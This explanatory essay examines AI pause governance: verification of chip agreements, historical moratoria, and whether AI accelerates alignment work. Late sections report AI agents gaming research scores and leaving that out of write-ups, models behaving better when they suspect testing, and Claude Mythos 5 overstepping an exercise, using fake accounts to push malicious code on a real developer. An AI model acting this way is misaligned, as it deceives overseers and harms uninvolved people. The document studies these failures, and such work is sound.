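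Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, calls this "building the brakes". He doubts that restraint between rival countries would work for more than a few years, but thinks the case for having the option is strong. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a catalogue of about 400 research questions, MIRI's governance team calls the same thing an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt AI development on demand. The team expects the switch to be needed, but argues that even people who see no need for a halt should want humanity to be able to stop.

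The value of building the means to pause depends on whether governments will later try to use them. In the invented example used earlier, a twelve-month early pause yields 14.4 research-months and a four-month late one yields 20. Suppose campaigners can either take a 10% chance of winning the early pause, worth 1.4 research-months on average, or be sure of getting the means to pause built. If having those means raises the chance that a late pause holds from 20% to 70%, they add 10 research-months on average whenever governments attempt one. Building them is then the better use of campaigners' effort if the chance of such an attempt is above about 14%.

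### How long the parts take to build

A pause needs people who know where the chips are, ways to check what the chips are doing, legal authority to order a stop, agreed thresholds, and experts who can judge evidence about safety. Researchers have worked out the checking in most detail. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, estimated how long each method would take to get ready:

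| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras in data centres | Can start at once, if governments allow access |
| Equipment that infers a chip's job from signs such as power use | Under 2 years to develop, then months or years to mass-produce |
| Secure processors, in tamper-proof cases, added to existing chips | 1–3 years |
| New chips with better security built in | 2–5 years, including time to replace the old ones |
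| Chips that can run AI models but can't train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production; may be impossible |
| A data centre that both sides trust, for re-running samples of each other's work | Possibly years of joint work |
| Security that stops the best spy agencies from stealing models | Possibly many years |

If governments had started in November 2024, when Scher and Thiergart wrote, the added processors would have been ready between late 2025 and late 2027. If governments start in January 2027, the added processors will be ready between 2028 and 2030, and the new chips between 2029 and 2032. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues forecast automated AI research for 2027. If they are right, it is already too late for most of the technical methods, and a late pause would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and informers.

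That might be enough. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and they expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise combines chip checks with network taps, partial re-running of declared work and whistleblower programmes. Carlsmith adds that AI labour could speed up the engineering. But requiring inspectors in every large data centre is a much bigger political demand than requiring a sealed processor that reports only a chip's rough location. As of December 2026, no agreement gives American or Chinese inspectors such access to the other country's data centres.

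Checking training runs is also harder than counting chips. A data centre could keep a log of its chips' jobs, and a verifier could re-run a sample of them. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for an illegal run. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10^24 operations, but a site with 100,000 H100 chips could do that much work in about three hours. To rule out one illegal run in a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the site's chip-hours.

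Scher and Thiergart therefore favor the cruder method of limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. In their example, groups of 128 chips have fast internal connections and an outside link fast enough for a chatbot's answers but too slow for training. Inspectors could enforce this without seeing any code. But one isolated group running nonstop could reach 10^24 operations in about three months. If the limit on training were lowered, the limit on group size would have to fall too, or inspectors would need other checks.

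Some preparations are easy now but will become harder. Governments could track resales of advanced chips, and they could avoid putting AI data centres on sensitive military sites, where foreign inspectors will not be welcome. Scher and colleagues expect that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely hardware is to spread and new suppliers are to appear outside the few companies on which chip production now depends. Other preparations could backfire. Tighter export controls would leave fewer countries to monitor, but might push China to build up its own chip industry faster.

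Even good chip tracking works only for a limited time, because improving methods let developers do more with fewer chips. Carlsmith calculates that, at recent rates of improvement, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. A real pause would probably slow this progress, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though automated research could speed it up. Checking that nobody is secretly improving methods is much harder than finding chips. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no effective verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards.

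### Who can order a stop, and on what evidence

Governments could write much of the law for a pause without any new technology. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how societies shut down risky technologies, treats the off switch as an institution. Lawmakers must decide who may order a stop, what evidence that person needs and how a company can contest the order. They must also decide who is liable if the stop fails, comes too late or is unjustified. A government that settled these questions during an emergency would probably settle them badly, and an official who might be personally blamed for a mistaken stop would have good reason to wait.

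Governments already have some legal powers to restrict AI models. The US government restricted the release of Anthropic's Fable model in 2026. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the European market, and puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. These powers mostly concern what a company may sell and leave it free to train a stronger model.

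The biggest American step in 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now listed as SpaceX, signed on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies should set up:

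1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor who does the same.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold the board meetings by the end of January. The deadline for hiring the auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. Stan (2026), in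 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". None of the four layers sets a level of capability at which a company must stop, or lets anyone outside the company order it to stop. The auditors report to the company's own board, so a rival company or the Chinese government would learn little from their work.

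The Accord is still useful to people who want to be able to pause AI. It could create a group of auditors who know what happens inside AI companies, and its text leaves open the possibility that governments will eventually turn the measures into law. In October, the task force had also told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But if governments wanted a pause in early 2027, the Accord would mainly help them judge the danger and would hardly help them enforce the pause. Some campaigners want more than the Accord provides. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in October on Team Human, a public campaign that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

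### One pause or standing rules

Carlsmith would prefer rules that apply again at each new level of AI, much like the "responsible scaling policies" in which some companies say what safeguards they will need before they develop stronger models. He thinks it is misleading to imagine, as people often do, that governments will pause AI development once, researchers will make great progress on alignment during the pause, and the race will then resume as before.

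Before each potentially dangerous step, a developer would submit a safety case, a detailed argument, with evidence, that the step is safe. A government regulator would approve or refuse it. The standard could change with circumstances. For example, if a secret project were catching up, the regulator might accept a somewhat weaker case from a careful developer rather than let the secret project overtake that developer.

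Standing rules have two advantages over a single late pause. Nobody has to identify the last safe model in advance, because each model has to pass before the next one can begin. Inspectors and regulators also get regular practice, so their first real decision doesn't come during a crisis. Plan A's rising ceiling works similarly and shares the weakness that somebody has to know what to approve.

National regulators already do similar work. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and it can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors. Carlsmith thinks a similar body for AI could work within one country, but he is much less hopeful about an international one. To judge an American safety case, its staff would need to see American methods, and some of them might be working for China. Leaks would help the secret projects that the agreement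 was supposed to prevent, and so shorten the delay it could provide. A simple ban on new training would require much less sharing of secrets. Carlsmith accepts that if the danger were extreme, such a ban might be worth having at first, even without a plan for approving anything.

Countries might also disagree about who should judge when limits on AI can be relaxed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of safety experts. But one government might care more about unemployment and another about rogue AI, and either might be more or less cautious than the experts. The council could instead publish a list of technical problems for researchers to solve, which would make success easier to recognise. But companies would then work hard to solve the listed problems, and solving them might not make AI safe. Finke recommends a limit for a fixed period,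 during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for going further. Countries could then stop before agreeing on what counts as evidence of safety, but they would need the organisation from the first day of the agreement.

### What earlier moratoria left behind

Grace expects a first pause to make later ones easier. Three earlier moratoria give some evidence about this, but each led more clearly to lasting rules than to another moratorium.

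In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, which combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. The following February, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines. The scientists' pause didn't prevent a second one by people with less expertise. That summer, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months. As evidence built up that the experiments were safer than people had feared, the NIH loosened its rules.

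This is the closest precedent for Carlsmith's standing rules. It also shows that a habit of pausing is not always enough, because biologists had a well-known model for pausing research but no way to enforce it. In 2015, Berg and other veterans of the first debate joined a call to hold off on using gene editing to make babies. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited.

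The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty, while they negotiated one. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed. It carried out more than fifty tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, and the United States restarted within weeks. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. Yet in August 1963, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

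This case could support either argument. The halt kept negotiators talking about monitoring for three years, and a treaty followed. But the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout also pushed leaders to sign, and it took about thirty years for Washington and Moscow both to stop testing again. The clearest lesson is that governments banned the tests they could check, which supports building the means of checking first. Each side could detect explosions in the air from far away, but underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so the treaty left out underground tests, which continued until the early 1990s.

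In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading among mammals. Flu researchers had already begun a voluntary pause in January 2012, which they planned for 60 days but kept up for about a year. The government lifted its pause in December 2017 and began reviewing such projects individually. Officials sent only a handful of projects through the new review in its first years. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another funding pause.

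This is the best of the three cases for Grace, because people in the same field stopped three times in thirteen years. But the suspicion that Covid-19 came from a laboratory probably did more to bring about the 2025 order than any precedent. The government's pauses were also easy to impose, since officials only had to withhold government funding. The pauses did not stop research that other countries or private funders paid for.

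None of these cases can show what would have happened without the first pause. They are also famous, and a fair test would include proposed moratoria that never took effect, or that collapsed and left nothing behind. The biologists gave up a few months of publications, while AI companies would give up a large part of their business. OpenAI's two short pauses of its own training in 2026 are closer to the present question, but a company doesn't need treaties or inspectors to stop itself.

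### Brakes that nobody uses

Some people might want the means to pause without ever pausing. Tracking chips and guarding models would make it harder for terrorists to get dangerous AI even if development never stopped, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* offers this as a reason for people who aren't worried about alignment to support an Off Switch. If these measures provide most of the benefit on their own, there is less reason to accept the downsides of a pause.

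That is probably true for misuse and theft. It is much less true for loss of control, where the main benefit of a pause is more time for research, and a register of chips gives researchers no extra time until somebody acts on it. Standing rules fall in between. A company that knew a regulator could refuse its next model would have a reason to do more safety work beforehand, even if the regulator never refused one. The risk is that politicians build the means to pause instead of deciding when to use them, and think they have dealt with the problem.

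Early rules might also be badly designed. Better training methods can soon make any threshold far too high, and would do so to the limits in MIRI's treaty. Developers could also spread a training run over many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each replacing a single large one for 30% more money, which a determined government could easily afford. A rule that inspectors can tighten without new legislation would help with both problems, but would give the inspectors more power. A rule that is too strict also does harm, and Carlsmith worries that a clumsy early effort could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. The DNA rules were too strict, but they survived partly because the NIH could relax them quickly.

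### Who would control the brakes

The most serious objection to building the machinery early is that someone could abuse it, which Carlsmith counts among his main concerns about restraint. He is fairly relaxed about national regulators, because the body that approves a model doesn't need to own one. But there is no neutral regulator between countries, so the body that approves AI development could easily end up carrying it out too. Countries might merge their work into a single project, or one government might use AI to gain military supremacy and then impose the rules on everyone else. Governments would also need surveillance to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms, and Carlsmith finds this much more frightening than the surveillance needed to monitor chips.

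MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of the world getting locked into something like a permanent dictatorship as medium under an Off Switch and halt. It gives the same rating to today's light regulation, and a high one to an American government project that races for superintelligence. These ratings are judgements, as is Scher and colleagues' view that a race is more likely than their treaty to end in tyranny. The risk depends heavily on which powers a treaty includes. A treaty that only tracked chips would be much less dangerous than one that also watched researchers.

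Carlsmith suggests some protections, such as dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do and making their powers expire unless governments renew them. Finke points out that expiring powers have a drawback, because developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the time beforehand preparing to speed up.

Starting late would increase the danger of abuse. The checks that inspectors could begin immediately are intrusive, because they involve foreign officials in data centres and governments questioning staff. A secure processor that revealed only a chip's location, or a connection with too little bandwidth for training, would let governments enforce a pause while learning much less about what else people do with computers. Adding secure processors to existing chips would take one to three years, so a government that fears a surveillance state has its own reason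 to start now.

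## Whether near-human-level AI helps alignment more than it speeds up capabilities

A government or company that could stop AI just short of the dangerous level would still have to use the time well. Supporters of late delay think even a few months would achieve a lot, because they expect AI to be doing much of the alignment research by then. But the same AI can also make its successors more capable. If it speeds up capabilities more than alignment research, the danger will grow faster than the safety work at a company that waits for its help.

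The best evidence about capabilities is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Still, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. The evidence about alignment research comes from smaller experiments.

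### Research with a score to improve

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments. It used eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or training a language model. In each task, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, did the same job with the same AI coder, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

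A model's score compares its computing time with the best expert's. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, though with only eight tasks the true figure could be from about 1.2 to 4.4. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The best models' scores have doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Naively putting the new trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

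The models have become much faster at reaching a good result, but the quality of their final results has improved more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts' with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that were easy to check, usually scored in under ten minutes. On four of them, they tried hiding how the score worked, because researchers on real problems often have to invent their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, either drop could be chance. The experts had also worked with the scores visible, so the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage.

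An AI examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a wholly new component. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this may not be a weakness specific to AI. A limit of forty hours on one chip may favor sensible combinations of known methods.

Two teams with members at Anthropic have had AI agents do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which resembles people supervising AI smarter than they are. They scored results on a scale from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for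 about $18,000.

The team tried two of the agents' methods on other kinds of problem. One worked on mathematics and coding, and the other worked only on mathematics. The second method gave no clear improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training systems. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether their score rose.

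Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, retraining a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and checking the result against several benchmarks. The agents' best methods also reduced the fault on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

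Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven faults the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues say this was not a direct comparison, because the agents could try about 150 methods and improve them as they went, while the researchers got one attempt. But a late pause would have the same imbalance, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

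One part of the study comes close to testing what a late pause would require, a model making its successor safe. The team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 to retrain. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and this version lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is an impressive result for a weaker model in so little time, but the audit covered only the ten faults that people already knew how to look for.

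### Research that needs a new idea

Agents have done much worse when they had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 chip-hours to find a training method that beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had already found such a method, in a paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable's method didn't improve performance at all.

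Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Fable's notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. Newer models, which had probably learned the human method in training, still couldn't match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI has trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and that people would have to check everything it reports.

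Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score altogether. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave an agent six days and $3,000 of AI use for each, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the results. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), was how well people can control the personalities that language models adopt, which is close to alignment. On a scale of 1 to 6, reviewers gave the agent's paper on that question a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

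The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments with hardly any help, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' main weakness was judgement. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers rejected its drafts, it added caveats instead of changing direction.

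Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways in a second test on one of the questions, but stronger models have come out since. The most informative comparison is with the alignment study by Chen and colleagues, which also used Claude Opus 4.8. In that study, the model had benchmarks to improve and beat experienced safety researchers' proposals. When it instead had to decide for itself what would count as an answer, it wrote two papers that deserved rejection.

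### Why alignment is harder to check

Dickens's worry that AI will help most where progress is easy to measure therefore has some support. Whether this favours capabilities over alignment depends on how much of each field is easy to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., AISI, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they can't. Capabilities research is mostly a loop of crisp tasks, in which a developer trains a model, tests it on a benchmark, changes something and tests it again. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would do harm if people relied on it, but can't safely find out by relying on it. The researcher has to study substitutes, such as weaker models or artificial tests, and then judge how much they reveal about the powerful model.

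Mathematics shows how far AI can go when checking is easy. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. By summer, Fable 5 had scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In the autumn, AI solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, many with proofs that a computer could check line by line. These problems had defeated excellent mathematicians for decades, so the difficulty of a question is a poor guide to whether AI can answer it. An agent can try ten thousand wrong proofs without harm because a proof checker will reject them all.

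No program can check in this way whether a model that behaves well in a laboratory would also behave well when it had real power. Even deciding which safety experiments are worth doing is a matter of judgement. Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals, and their first ratings matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The resulting benchmark, TASTE (unrelated to TasteVal), has 92 pairs of proposals, with ratings that the researchers had discussed and felt sure of. People agree with its answers about 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort and 48% at its lowest. The test is slightly unfair to the models, which judged alone while the researchers could talk to each other. But the results also show that human judgement is a weak standard here, which makes it hard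 to train AI to do better.

People could make alignment work easier to check by writing better tests. Wen and colleagues expect test writing to become the main bottleneck, because their agents can make progress on almost any problem that has a good metric. But writing tests may be hard to automate. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current research agents were poor at locating where an AI had cheated.

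Human researchers also make mistakes in fuzzy work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments forced them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this kind of correction, because the experiment that exposed a mistake might be the release of a dangerous AI. They also argue that AIs' mistakes could be harder to catch than people's, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be those that reviewers miss. AIs doing research may also share mistakes, because they are often copies of one model. If a hundred copies all assume that a certain test reveals deception, a hundred reassuring results provide little more evidence than one.

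Faster alignment research could therefore do harm. A company with a thousand convincing but mistaken AI-written reports might release a model that it would have held back if slower research had left it aware that its alignment work was unfinished.

### What the slow part does to the whole

Work that AI can't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go. Suppose a project takes ten months, and AI makes 70% of the work ten times as fast but doesn't help with the other 30%. The first part shrinks from seven months to 0.7 and the rest still takes three, so the project takes 3.7 months and goes only 2.7 times as fast. If AI makes 95% of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 1.45 months and goes 6.9 times as fast.

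| Share of work that AI doesn't speed up | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest goes 100 times as fast | Limit, however fast the rest goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

These shares are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that even in capabilities research, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Tests by Owen and Bye, and by Kirgis and colleagues, also suggest that some capabilities research is hard for AI, though Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier progress depends on open-ended work. But if METR is right that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, capabilities can advance a long way without AI doing open-ended work.

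Suppose each new generation of models would take 24 months of alignment research and 24 months of capabilities research without AI, done in parallel. Suppose also that AI can't speed up 30% of the alignment work or 5% of the capabilities work, but makes the rest ten times as fast. The capabilities research then takes 3.5 months and the alignment research takes 8.9. A company that releases the model as soon as it is capable enough will still have 5.4 months of safety work left, even though AI has made that work 2.7 times as fast. In a race, AI can therefore help alignment a great deal and still leave people less safe.

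A pause changes this, because the company can stop capabilities research for 5.4 months and finish the safety work. During the pause, it matters how much AI helps alignment in absolute terms, even if it would have helped capabilities more. Whether AI helps alignment more than capabilities still matters before the pause, while the company is building models up to the stopping point, and again afterwards.

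A speed-up of 2.7 may still not be enough to make late delay better. In the invented example used earlier, a four-month late delay was worth more than an equally likely twelve-month early one only if late research ran at more than 3.6 times normal speed. If AI can't speed up 30% of the work, the overall speed-up can't exceed 3.3, even if AI does everything else instantly. If AI makes the rest ten times as fast, the share it can't speed up has to be a little under 20%. The case for late delay therefore requires AI to be useful for most kinds of alignment research, however good it is at some of them.

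By the same arithmetic, early time is worth most for the questions that AI is likely to be bad at, as long as people can study them without the later models. In the 24-month example, people have to do 7.2 months of the alignment research themselves. If they do half of that before the late pause, the pause can be 3.6 months shorter. If they instead spend those 3.6 months on work that AI will later do ten times as fast, they shorten the pause by only about 11 days.

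### What a pause could do about it

Supporters of late delay have two good replies. The first is that a pause frees resources that a racing company would spend on capabilities. Suppose a company's safety team has 5% of its agents and chips, and a pause raises its share to 50%. By Cotra's rule of thumb, in which labour and computing power matter about equally, the safety research that agents can do would go ten times as fast even if the agents got no better. The agents in the alignment experiments cost so little that chips would probably be the main limit.

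A pause would also free up people. If enough capabilities researchers moved to alignment to double the number working on the 30% that AI can't do, and the work divided neatly, the 8.9 months in the example would fall to 5.3. The real gain would be smaller because newcomers would know the problems less well. Existing safety researchers would also have more time for hard problems. Wen and colleagues argue for automation on the grounds that every hour a person spends on a well-defined problem is an hour not spent on vaguer problems that need human judgement. If agents took over the well-defined problems, someone who now spends 70% of the week on them would have more than three times as long for the others, minus the time spent checking the agents' work.

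The second reply is that a very large effort can help even where checking is unreliable. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good, and a reviewer approves 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. One review leaves eight good ideas among about 198 bad ones. If ideas must pass five reviews that make independent mistakes, on average about three good ideas and a third of a bad one remain, few enough for people to study closely. Writing and reviewing 1,000 proposals would be impractical for a team of human researchers, but AI could do it in days. The hidden-score test in TasteVal also gives some hope, since Opus 5.0 did about half as well as the best experts when it had to guess how its work would be judged. That would be poor for a single researcher, but it is useful if a company can run thousands of copies.

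The calculation depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If all five are copies of one model and miss the same flaws, the four extra reviews remove no more bad ideas, and only about 4% of the approved ideas are good. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem about research in general. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, though they have learned from much of the same text. A company that paused alone might have access only to its own models, while an international agreement could let researchers check one developer's work with another's models.

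## Whether developers and governments would stop in time

A late pause helps only if people notice that AI is close to the dangerous level and those in charge then stop, at the point when they have the most to lose by stopping. Grace doubts that anyone would notice in time, and Dickens doubts that anyone would stop. Both wrote in mid-2026, before most of the evidence was available. Since then, OpenAI has twice stopped some of its own training, and companies and governments have had to respond to AI agents that attacked real targets without permission.

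### How fast a dangerous ability can arrive

Hacking is the dangerous ability people can measure best, because a model either gets into a system or fails. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI, which built the simulation. The institute then built harder networks. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, and this time planted no weak point for a model to find.

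UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

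Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the success rate rose from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with its successor.

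A pass-or-fail test can make steady progress look like a leap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compared the same two generations on challenges of graded difficulty that used real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the hardest group. Someone following those scores would have seen that Sol could solve some of the challenges before Astra arrived.

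Even people who followed such scores underestimated the pace. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that pace too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a government plans to act when models are two doublings short of a dangerous level, it has 16 months to arrange a halt at the older rate but a little over nine at the newer one, which is too short if the halt takes a year to negotiate.

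OpenAI did notice this danger before release. Its safety rules define a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level, and it treated the uncertainty as a reason to act. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company had delayed the release.

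This is good evidence for people who would wait, since a company recognised a threshold it had written in advance and didn't demand proof. But the delay was short. OpenAI added safeguards, and Astra was on sale by 11 September, five weeks after the company raised the alarm. According to SecurityWeek, the released model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The threshold triggered precautions, as OpenAI intended, but a late pause would need one that triggers a stop.

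The ability that matters most for a late pause is AI research, and companies can change their own thresholds for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research and development. An update may well improve a threshold, but it also means that a company's promise to stop at a certain point depends on how the company defines that point when it gets there.

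### Tests that the model recognises

Testing what a model would choose to do is harder, because the model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic measured something narrower than this awareness, looking for signs inside the model that it had shaped a choice. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour,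 or in which direction.

Suspecting a test can change a model's behaviour in either direction. The model may behave better than usual because someone is watching. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they tended to cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

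If the effect is real, a clean result is much less informative. Someone who ran the first version of that task twenty times would almost certainly catch the model cheating, but at a 7% cheating rate, they would see no cheating in twenty runs about 23% of the time.

A model may also behave worse if it thinks no real people can get hurt. In July, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

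To find out why, the institute re-created the exercise in simulation and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but less striking results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe nothing is real.

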